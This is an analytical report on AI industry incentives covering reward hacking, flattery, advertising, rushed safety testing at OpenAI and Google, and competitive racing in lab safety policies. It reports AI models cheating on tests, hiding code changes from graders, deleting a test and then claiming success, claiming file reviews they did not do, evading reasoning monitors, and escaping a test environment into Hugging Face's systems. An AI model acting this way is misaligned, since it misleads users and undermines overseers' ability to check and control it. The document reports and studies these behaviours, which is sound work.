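
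The newest models cheat less, at least on some tests. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rates in an April comparison of models on impossible coding problems, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the model's system card. It still cheated 37.5% of the time under one condition and 20% under another.

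Anthropic has also begun to measure whether its models disclose cheating, using a test it designed itself. It took records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from the automated grader, and asked models to summarise the work without mentioning the changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, disclosed them 96.2% of the time. The other summaries, about one in 26, would mislead a reader.

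Outside researchers have also found a lot of cheating. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models hard software problems in an environment where they could not reach the answers. Nearly all of them still searched the project's history for the official fix, and some also searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the software or for hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, so a customer who gives an agent routine work may see very little of it. Gui thinks the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked the answers.

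Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. After seeing an accepted cheating solution, 94% of the agents copied one. They kept cheating on new problems and even after a rejection. This is a particular concern for companies that run many agents on the same code.

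*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research group Transluce, has the best figures for real work. It examined 8,600 coding sessions, using a language model to judge the records. In a public collection of sessions, agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of cases and seriously weakened or avoided checks on their work in 1.9%. One agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set. Among Transluce's own sessions the rates were 0.1% and zero, so users, tasks and models evidently make a large difference. At the 1.8% rate, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a month would get about 18 seriously misleading reports.

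### The cheating that nobody catches

Programmers can push a lab to fix only the cheating they notice. Suppose a model produces 100 crude cheats and 100 subtle ones in a month, and customers notice and complain about 90 of the crude ones and 10 of the subtle ones. If the lab then eliminates every crude cheat, complaints fall by 90%, but cheating falls by only half. Both the lab and its customers may believe the problem is nearly solved.

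Training can make this worse if the reward penalises only detected cheating, because the model can still learn to cheat in ways that escape detection. Anthropic's tests on hidden cases and impossible tasks are useful because they check for cheating that a customer would miss.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much a buyer might miss. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small tool for reading data files to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agents could see one set of tests, which checked the program's features separately. A second, hidden set checked whether the same features worked together, as the instructions required. In a database, for instance, the visible tests might check sorting records into groups and combining tables, and a hidden test would do both at once. The researchers define the gap as

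*gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed*

Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The gaps between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the program. The largest was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on those over 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Letting the agents work longer did not reliably help.

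Zhao and colleagues call all of this reward hacking, which is too strong. An agent that honestly tried to connect the features and failed would have the same gap as one that cheated. Some cases are clearly cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests. But a buyer who relies on the visible tests gets a broken program whether or not the agent cheated, and the size of the gap shows how little the buyer can learn from those tests.

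Weaker models had larger gaps, although their visible scores were similar. This matters for software such as Copilot, which sends simpler tasks to cheaper models. If the customer judges the result only by the tests it supplied, the cheaper model will seem to work about as well for less money.

### Who pays, and what they reward

AI companies often argue about which kind of customer keeps them honest. Anthropic has made the most explicit case against advertising. In February 2026, it said that Claude would carry no ads. *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* noted that OpenAI had announced plans for ads in some versions of ChatGPT days earlier.

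Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into possible causes, such as stress or habits. One with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company for getting people to spend more time with the assistant, although the most useful conversation might be short. Anthropic adds that many conversations are deeply personal, that labs don't fully understand how the goals they set shape a model's behaviour, and that advertising tends to expand once a company depends on it.

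OpenAI has justified ads mainly as a way to pay for free and low-cost access, and says they don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The access argument is serious because many people can't or won't pay $20 a month. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* found that most consumers surveyed would accept ads in exchange for free use, though they disliked ads that blur the line between information and promotion. Anthropic concedes that other companies might reasonably choose differently. Its case against ads is a prediction about incentives, and it offered no measurements of how ads change a model's answers.

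The refusal was also fairly cheap for Anthropic, which has a much smaller consumer audience than OpenAI and so gave up less advertising revenue. Anthropic then used the decision in a marketing campaign, with commercials during the Super Bowl. It has kept its word so far. Rijo found no advertising tier or sponsored answers in the October prospectus. But Anthropic did not rule out changing its mind, and promised only to be open about its reasons if it does.

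Advertising can't explain ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, because it didn't yet carry ads. A free or subscription product can still give a lab a reason to flatter users, since they decide whether to come back. That weakens the idea that a lab can prevent flattery just by avoiding advertising.

Revenue from businesses can also reward inefficiency when customers are billed by usage. Suppose an assistant could settle a question in one reply but takes five. With ads, the seller gets more chances to show one. With a fixed subscription, it bears the cost of four extra replies and earns nothing more. With usage-based billing, the customer pays roughly five times as much. Anthropic, which warned against rewarding time spent with an assistant, earns most of its revenue from usage charges. Business customers can at least see what they are charged, while users of a free chatbot get no record of the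 time they lose.

So the case for business revenue is strongest where the buyer can check the work, and code is unusually easy to check. Office work is often closer to the case of the flattered entrepreneur. A manager who asks an assistant to comment on a proposal may prefer praise, and the employer, who pays for the subscription, won't see the conversation. An employer that judges the product by how much staff use and like it may pay for flattery too.

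There is little direct evidence on whether office workers reward flattery. OpenAI found that feedback from ChatGPT users in general can favour agreeable answers, and there's no obvious reason this would change at work, though people may want accurate criticism more when their job depends on it. Anthropic tests for flattery in the models it sells for documents and spreadsheets, but those tests measure the model's behaviour rather than what office workers reward. In about 4,100 simulated sessions judged by another AI model, Sonnet 5.5 showed less flattery or excessive agreement than Sonnet 5.

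There is better evidence that office users could miss poor work. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 leading agents on reviewing collections of code or text documents. In two-thirds of the runs the agent didn't open all the files, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. Agents that overstated their work missed planted defects almost twice as often as those that looked at every file. A programmer may discover such an omission when the software breaks, but a lawyer who receives a confident summary of 40 contracts would have to open them to learn that the agent had read only 30.

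## Safety testing and reporting before release at OpenAI and Google

Customers can't repeat the safety tests a lab runs before releasing a model, so they depend on the lab to test for long enough and publish what it finds. In 2024 and 2025, critics accused OpenAI of rushing its tests of GPT-4o and o3. They also criticised OpenAI for selling GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google for publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late.

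A lab may hurry a release because customers are waiting to pay or because a competitor is about to launch. These pressures overlap, since a competitor's launch matters partly because customers may leave, but they should produce different evidence. If the cause is customers' money, there should be evidence of sales targets, contracts or a feature that a large buyer requested. If the cause is competition, the launch date should depend on the competitor's, even when the product is free.

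### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was the first big chance to apply OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

Three anonymous sources said OpenAI's safety team was under pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests began.

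OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* also cites an anonymous member of the preparedness team who thought there had been enough time. The team's representative conceded that the timing was "squeezed", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. The two sides largely agree that the schedule was tight but disagree about whether it allowed enough time. Many of the employees who objected had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they minded that OpenAI had treated its new safety process as an afterthought.

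GPT-4o also received testing beyond that week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June. But the last six weeks of that period came after the launch, so testing done then could not have delayed it.

None of these accounts attributes an injury to the short testing schedule. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 came from a later update to GPT-4o. The rushed tests covered catastrophic risks, so another month of those tests would probably not have prevented the flattery.

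OpenAI seems to have chosen the launch date more to compete with Google than to serve business customers. It held its event the day before Google opened its annual I/O conference, and it offered GPT-4o to free users as well as paying ones. This is an inference from the timing, since the employees' published complaints that leaders had fixed a date don't establish why leaders chose it.

### Jan Leike's resignation

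Four days after the announcement, Jan Leike explained publicly why he had resigned from OpenAI. He had helped lead its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team the same week.

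Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. He didn't dispute the complaint about computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised Leike's team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, and the company's own records could show whether it kept that promise.

Leike's statement deserves considerable weight because he gave his name and left a senior job. Some caution is warranted because he joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, though that was not a surprising move for a safety researcher. The statement is better evidence about how OpenAI divided its resources than about any particular release, because his team did long-term research and didn't run the GPT-4o tests. The phrase "shiny products" suggests pressure to serve customers more than pressure to beat a competitor's release date, but Leike named no customer, contract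 or sales target.

### Days for o3

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough tests with fewer people and resources. GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in March 2023. OpenAI's system card for o3 and a smaller model is dated 16 April, five days after the article.

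All eight sources were anonymous, but they outnumbered those in the GPT-4o case and included people outside the company, who had less reason to repeat an internal grievance. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. No one in the coverage linked the short test period to an actual harm.

This is the clearest evidence of a race. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI had few close competitors when it tested GPT-4, which fits that explanation. But comparing o3 with GPT-4 slightly exaggerates the decline in testing. GPT-4 was a new generation of model and OpenAI had less experience of testing, while o3 followed an earlier reasoning model, o1, so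 some of the tests already existed.

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* treated the report as apparent confirmation of Leike's complaint. The report does support his general charge that safety work was losing out, but it concerns a different problem, which OpenAI could have fixed separately. Leike described a shortage of computing power for research, while the eight sources described a shortage of time before a launch.

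### Whether automated tests can replace months of work

OpenAI's reply deserves serious consideration, because a lot of testing can fit into a short period. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex and checked the results for misbehaviour. A person spending five minutes on each task would need 4,500 hours, or more than two working years. Software can also repeat the same tests on every new version, which expert teams rarely have time to do.

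Automated tests mostly find the problems someone thought to look for. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but some of its human testers felt that something was off. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Running more tests of the same kind also doesn't help much if the model recognises them. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour.

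Some safety tests also require human participants. To learn whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, researchers can run an "uplift trial", in which one group attempts related but harmless tasks with the model and another group attempts them without it. Recruiting participants and giving them time to work is hard to do in a few days.

Outside experts could test OpenAI's reply by continuing to work on the released model for six months and recording when they found each serious problem. The shorter schedule would be defensible if the automated tests had already caught nearly all of these problems in the first week, but not if experts were still finding dangerous abilities in the third month. A lab could also plant known faults in a copy of a model and count how many its short process caught, since the number of days alone doesn't show whether the testing was adequate.

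In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak in the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. Finding a serious flaw this quickly suggests that testing doesn't always have to take months. But the six hours didn't include the time OpenAI needed to build the safeguards, repair them, and have someone check the repair.

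OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaign with outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The newsletter's writer, Shakeel Hashim, accepts that GPT-5.5 may well be safe, but objects that the public has to take OpenAI's word for that and that OpenAI could have released the model whatever AISI found.

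### GPT-4.1, sold to programmers without a report

On 14 April 2025, three days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions without a system card. It sold them only through the API, and they scored higher than GPT-4o on coding tests (Willison, *GPT-4.1*, 2025). In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said the company would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

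Anyone could see that the card was missing, and OpenAI confirmed that this was deliberate, so the case doesn't depend on anonymous sources. OpenAI's reasoning is fairly sensible, because if a lab has already tested a more capable model and found it safe enough, a weaker one is unlikely to add much catastrophic risk. OpenAI made the argument in more detail in May, when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. It said the model offered no new ways of interacting with it and so didn't need the same reporting as more capable models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

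The argument works less well for ordinary misuse. A weaker model can still be easier to trick than a stronger one, and businesses that build it into their products need to know that. OpenAI had published safety scores for GPT-4.1 by the time it launched in ChatGPT, but programmers had already been able to build on the model for a month. It scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, behind both o3 and the small GPT-4o mini, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*. It scored much higher, 0.96, on jailbreak attempts written by people. An insurer choosing between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini for a customer chatbot could have used the comparison on the first day programmers had access.

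At least one OpenAI customer, the programmer Manton Reece, noticed the missing report and called it "a little concerning," though he said he didn't want to overreact (Reece, 2025). Nothing suggests that OpenAI lost business as a result, and there is no documented harm.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, the release most directly aimed at paying programmers, without a safety report. Leaving out a report saves some work and can avoid publishing an awkward score, but no witness or document shows that OpenAI skipped it to sell the model sooner. No competitor's launch explains the omission either. OpenAI decided which models deserved a report, using its own definition of "frontier".

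### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* that Google still hadn't published a safety report two weeks after the launch, and that critics said this broke commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit. In *Google breaks its promises*, the newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and pointed out that Google's announcement didn't mention safety.

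On 16 April, Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), promising a detailed technical report once the models were generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", according to *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the model's launch.

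Google said in its defence that it publishes technical reports only for models that have moved beyond an experimental stage, and that it holds back some safety findings for a separate audit (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). Waiting to publish has some merit, because a lab may change a preview before the final release, but people can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product. The policy also allows a lab to delay a report by continuing to label the model experimental.

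In August, British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust. Google replied that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks" and that AISI and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Both could be right, because the complaint was about publication and the reply was about testing. Google may have tested the model properly but left outsiders unable to judge the tests while the model was already in use.

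The dates are clear, but they are weak evidence of motive. Google was competing hard with OpenAI that spring, and either that competition or a slow internal review would explain why it launched first and wrote the report afterwards. No staff member or document in this coverage links the report's delay to a competitor's release date or to a customer, and none of the critics identified anyone harmed by the delay.

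### Testing periods and outside access in 2026

The best recent information on testing periods comes from a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access any outside tester had to GPT-5.5 before release was between two and three weeks, and Google DeepMind reported the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic didn't give a figure for Claude Opus 4.7. In 2025, METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

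These periods are longer than the days that testers described for o3, but they are maximums, and some testers may have had much less. Testers also have limited staff time, which is partly why METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly. It was working on a longer assessment of OpenAI's risks, to be repeated on a regular schedule. Launch dates don't limit the time for such a review in the same way, but it can stop a particular launch only if OpenAI agrees to wait for it.

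Testers now get fairly deep access to the models. OpenAI offers some of them a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and lets those who need it read the model's reasoning. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also showed AISI unpublished details of its safeguards. Google gives testers a version with the relevant safety filters switched off. Both companies limit the number of requests, but allow testers more than they allow ordinary customers.

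The labs keep more control over what testers can publish. OpenAI must approve the release of results from pre-launch tests, and it makes the final decision on what goes into its system card. Testers can publish freely if they repeat the work on the released model, but by then customers are already using it. Google publishes its own summary of the findings. It also told the institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card hadn't mentioned them.

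Both companies pay some testers. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result, and Google says much the same. OpenAI says AISI, METR and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, have no financial ties to the company apart from free credits to run the tests. That arrangement is probably the best protection against a tester softening its findings to keep a client.

### Testing after the Hugging Face breach

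Pre-release tests can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws to escape, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The breach harmed a company that had not bought the models, and a later launch date wouldn't have prevented it because OpenAI had not yet released them.

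OpenAI's practice had a gap. The company told the Future of Life Institute that many of its own staff were already using GPT-5.5 before outside testers finished their work on it. Outside experts also doubted that OpenAI had put in place its own safeguards for such internal use. They had raised the same doubt in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI replied that its framework hadn't required the safeguards in that case, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

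After the breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, it added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, then restricted access for a period before most staff could use the model for coding. It also paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. These steps slowed OpenAI while it was competing with other labs, which is evidence against the idea that it will always put speed first, although it took them only after its models had attacked another company.

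OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on launch day, 3 September, and keeps a public log of later corrections. On 22 September, for example, it corrected health-test scores that a faulty setup had distorted. The card also reports that Astra can sometimes evade the software that monitors its reasoning when researchers tell it to, and that OpenAI considers it harder to monitor than the previous model. A company that only wanted to reassure buyers would have left these findings out. This reporting is much better than the reporting for GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it doesn't prove that the testing period was long enough.

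It is less clear who will do this work in future. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams, as part of streamlining before a share offering. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If the newspaper is right, investors would add to the pressure from customers and competitors.

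### How the AI Safety Index grades labs

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most prominent attempt to compare labs' safety practices from outside. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, using fixed standards rather than ranking the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

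The institute converts the experts' letter grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 3.0 for a B, and averages them in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The table shows the three highest-ranked companies.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
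| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Testing before release falls under the risk assessment domain, where OpenAI narrowly came first because it tested for more dangers and used more outside testers. But that domain counts for only a sixth of the overall score. If OpenAI's grade there had risen from C+ to A, its overall score would have gone up by about 0.28, enough only for a C+. For a buyer who wants to know whether a lab tests properly, the evidence for that domain is more useful than the overall grade.

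That evidence is more useful than the letter grades. The experts found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model assessed for the index, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its own safety tests. How long outsiders have access to a model is only part of one indicator, so a lab could shorten that time a lot with little effect on its grade.

The index has other weaknesses. Its staff can't verify most of what companies tell them, and a secretive lab scores badly even if its private work is good. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. That measures agreement with a policy more than the quality of the company's testing. OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment also predates the Hugging Face breach.

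### What the law now requires

In 2025, reporting on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on voluntary promises. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 make part of this reporting a legal duty. The largest labs must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially changed frontier model, and must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The institute describes these laws as in force or due to take effect.

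Under such a rule, Google could not wait until three weeks after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish its first report on the model, if the law counted it as a frontier model and its preview as a deployment. OpenAI could still argue that a model like GPT-4.1 needs no report, but it would have to use the law's definition of a frontier model instead of its own.

Labs that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified outside evaluators assess their models, and to give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. Labs can skip this if a model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or if they can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. The code is voluntary, but it is one way to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission gained powers to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in BISI's *International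 AI Safety Report 2026*.

The American reporting duties would have changed less about the testing of GPT-4o and o3, because they require a lab to describe its outside testing but don't set a minimum number of days for it. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the lab and will see unredacted documents, but the audit checks whether the lab followed its own safety framework, so a lab whose framework promised a week of tests could pass by testing for a week.

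## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

A lab that has to follow its own frontier safety policy can still rewrite it. OpenAI changed its policy in April 2025, and Anthropic in February 2026, to make some protections depend on how other labs behave. Such a rule can keep a careful lab from falling behind a careless one, but it can also let the least careful lab set the standard for everyone.

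### OpenAI's competitor clause

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025, one day before the o3 system card. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that if another lab "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". This is an exception to the framework's usual rule that a dangerous ability requires safeguards.

OpenAI set four conditions for the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than, presumably, the competitor's.

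The conditions suggest that OpenAI expects its safeguards to prevent less harm once a competitor's are weaker. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and a competitor releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50. A determined criminal can now use the competitor's model, so OpenAI's extra strictness prevents less harm than before, while still using computing power and sometimes frustrating honest customers. That strictness would still prevent some harm, because some criminals will only try ChatGPT. How far OpenAI could loosen its rules would depend largely on its own estimate of how many such criminals there are.

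Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The clause's main weakness is that OpenAI decides which systems are high-risk and which safeguards are comparable, and it would make those decisions just when a competitor with looser rules was trying to win its customers. The fourth condition prevents two labs with the same clause from repeatedly loosening their safeguards in response to each other. The stricter lab could loosen its safeguards only to just above the other's level, and the other would have no grounds to loosen its own. But a lab with no such policy could still lead the others to loosen their safeguards almost to its own level.

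### Anthropic's narrower commitment to pause

Anthropic's change went further. Its earlier policy included what its changelog described in 2024 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the old policy defined capability levels and the protections required at each level to keep risk acceptable. Those requirements applied regardless of what other labs did.

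The rewritten policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still commits to delay in some situations, which the table summarises. A "highly capable" model here is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

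| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' protections, and delay until it can |
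| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor may be careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other three. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases too, but that is much weaker than a promise. The difference matters because a lab has the most to lose by stopping when the race is close, as it currently is between Anthropic and OpenAI.

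Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which labs acting separately produce a result that none of them wants. It argues that if one lab paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

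Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and leaves Anthropic to decide for itself whether a model's benefits exceed its dangers. He also says Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, but he credits the old policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own.

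The new policy makes it harder for Anthropic to quietly use competitors as an excuse. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because other labs' models already pose similar risks, the risk report that makes this argument needs explicit approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, but the announcement doesn't mention any such approval.

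There is only indirect evidence that revenue influenced the rewrite. Anthropic was a tiny business when it adopted its first policy in September 2023, so a pause would have cost it far more by the time of the rewrite. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", but no document ties the new wording to a customer or a sales target.

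### Why a lab that values safety might still race

An example with invented numbers shows the problem Anthropic describes. Two labs compete for a market worth $100 billion to the winner. Each can race or slow down. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has an 80% chance.

Racing also risks a catastrophe that leaves both labs with nothing. The chance is 10% if one lab races and 20% if both do. The table gives each lab's expected payoff in billions of dollars, with Lab A's first.

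| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| Lab A races | 72, 18 | 40, 40 |

If Lab B slows down, Lab A expects $72 billion from racing and $50 billion from slowing down. If Lab B races, Lab A expects $40 billion from racing and $18 billion from slowing down. Racing pays better in both cases, and Lab B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and expect $40 billion each, although each would expect $50 billion if both slowed down.

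Lab A still does better by racing even if it gives some weight to harm to the public. Suppose it counts $200 billion of harm to other people, twice the value of the whole market. If Lab B slows down, racing is worth $52 billion to Lab A and slowing down is worth $50 billion. If Lab B races, racing is worth $0 and slowing down is worth −$2 billion. Lab A would do better by slowing down only if it counted more than $220 billion of harm.

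A lab that fully counted a $1 trillion disaster would slow down in this example whatever its competitor did. To justify racing, it would have to believe that the world is safer with a careful lab in the lead, a benefit the table leaves out. Anthropic holds this view, and it could be right if the leading lab's safety research spreads to others or governments listen to that lab more. But every lab can believe this about itself, and a company whose revenue depends on staying ahead has a strong financial reason to.

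Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to Gan's summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities also make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

The two-lab example gives a similar result. Suppose one racing lab creates a 40% risk and two create an 80% risk. A lab that races alone gets 48, less than the 50 it would get if both slowed down. If its competitor races, it gets 10 by racing too and 12 by slowing down. Slowing down is better in both cases, so neither lab races. The threshold is a 37.5% risk from one racing lab. Just below it, both labs race despite a nearly 75% chance of losing everything, so self-interest restrains them only when the danger is extreme.

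### Three reasons to hurry

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the size of each reason for racing separately. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. They use a fixed 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

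Slowing down helps because safety research continues during the delay, so a lab knows more about how to control each new level of capability when it reaches it. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is *1 − e^(−H)*. When *H* is small, it nearly equals the probability. A 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39.

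For a racing lab, the required reduction per month is

*r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π*

The first term is *discounting*. Money is worth more now than later, so a month's delay costs money even without competitors. Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month.

The second is the *hazard externality*, the risk that a lab imposes on others. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but each lab counts only its own loss. With *N* = 3 labs, a delay therefore has to remove three times as much danger before a lab will accept it, which adds 0.50%.

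The third is the *contest* for commercial leadership. *κ* measures how much a head start helps, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, which Gan assumes is half. At Gan's value of *κ*, 0.075, the contest adds 7.5%, and a lab one year ahead of two competitors who are level with each other wins 55% of the time instead of a third of the time.

The three terms total about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the same speed for every lab, no lab could gain a head start, and the labs would count all their losses together. They would then accept any month of delay that removed more than 0.25%. The table shows the outcomes.

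| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

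Ending the contest alone would lower the risk by 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule achieves. The contest's share is smaller if the labs first have to count all the harm they impose on each other. That change would cut the risk to 33%, and ending the contest would then account for only 39% of the total reduction. Neither cause has a single correct share, because the two multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65%.

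### What one lab's pause would achieve

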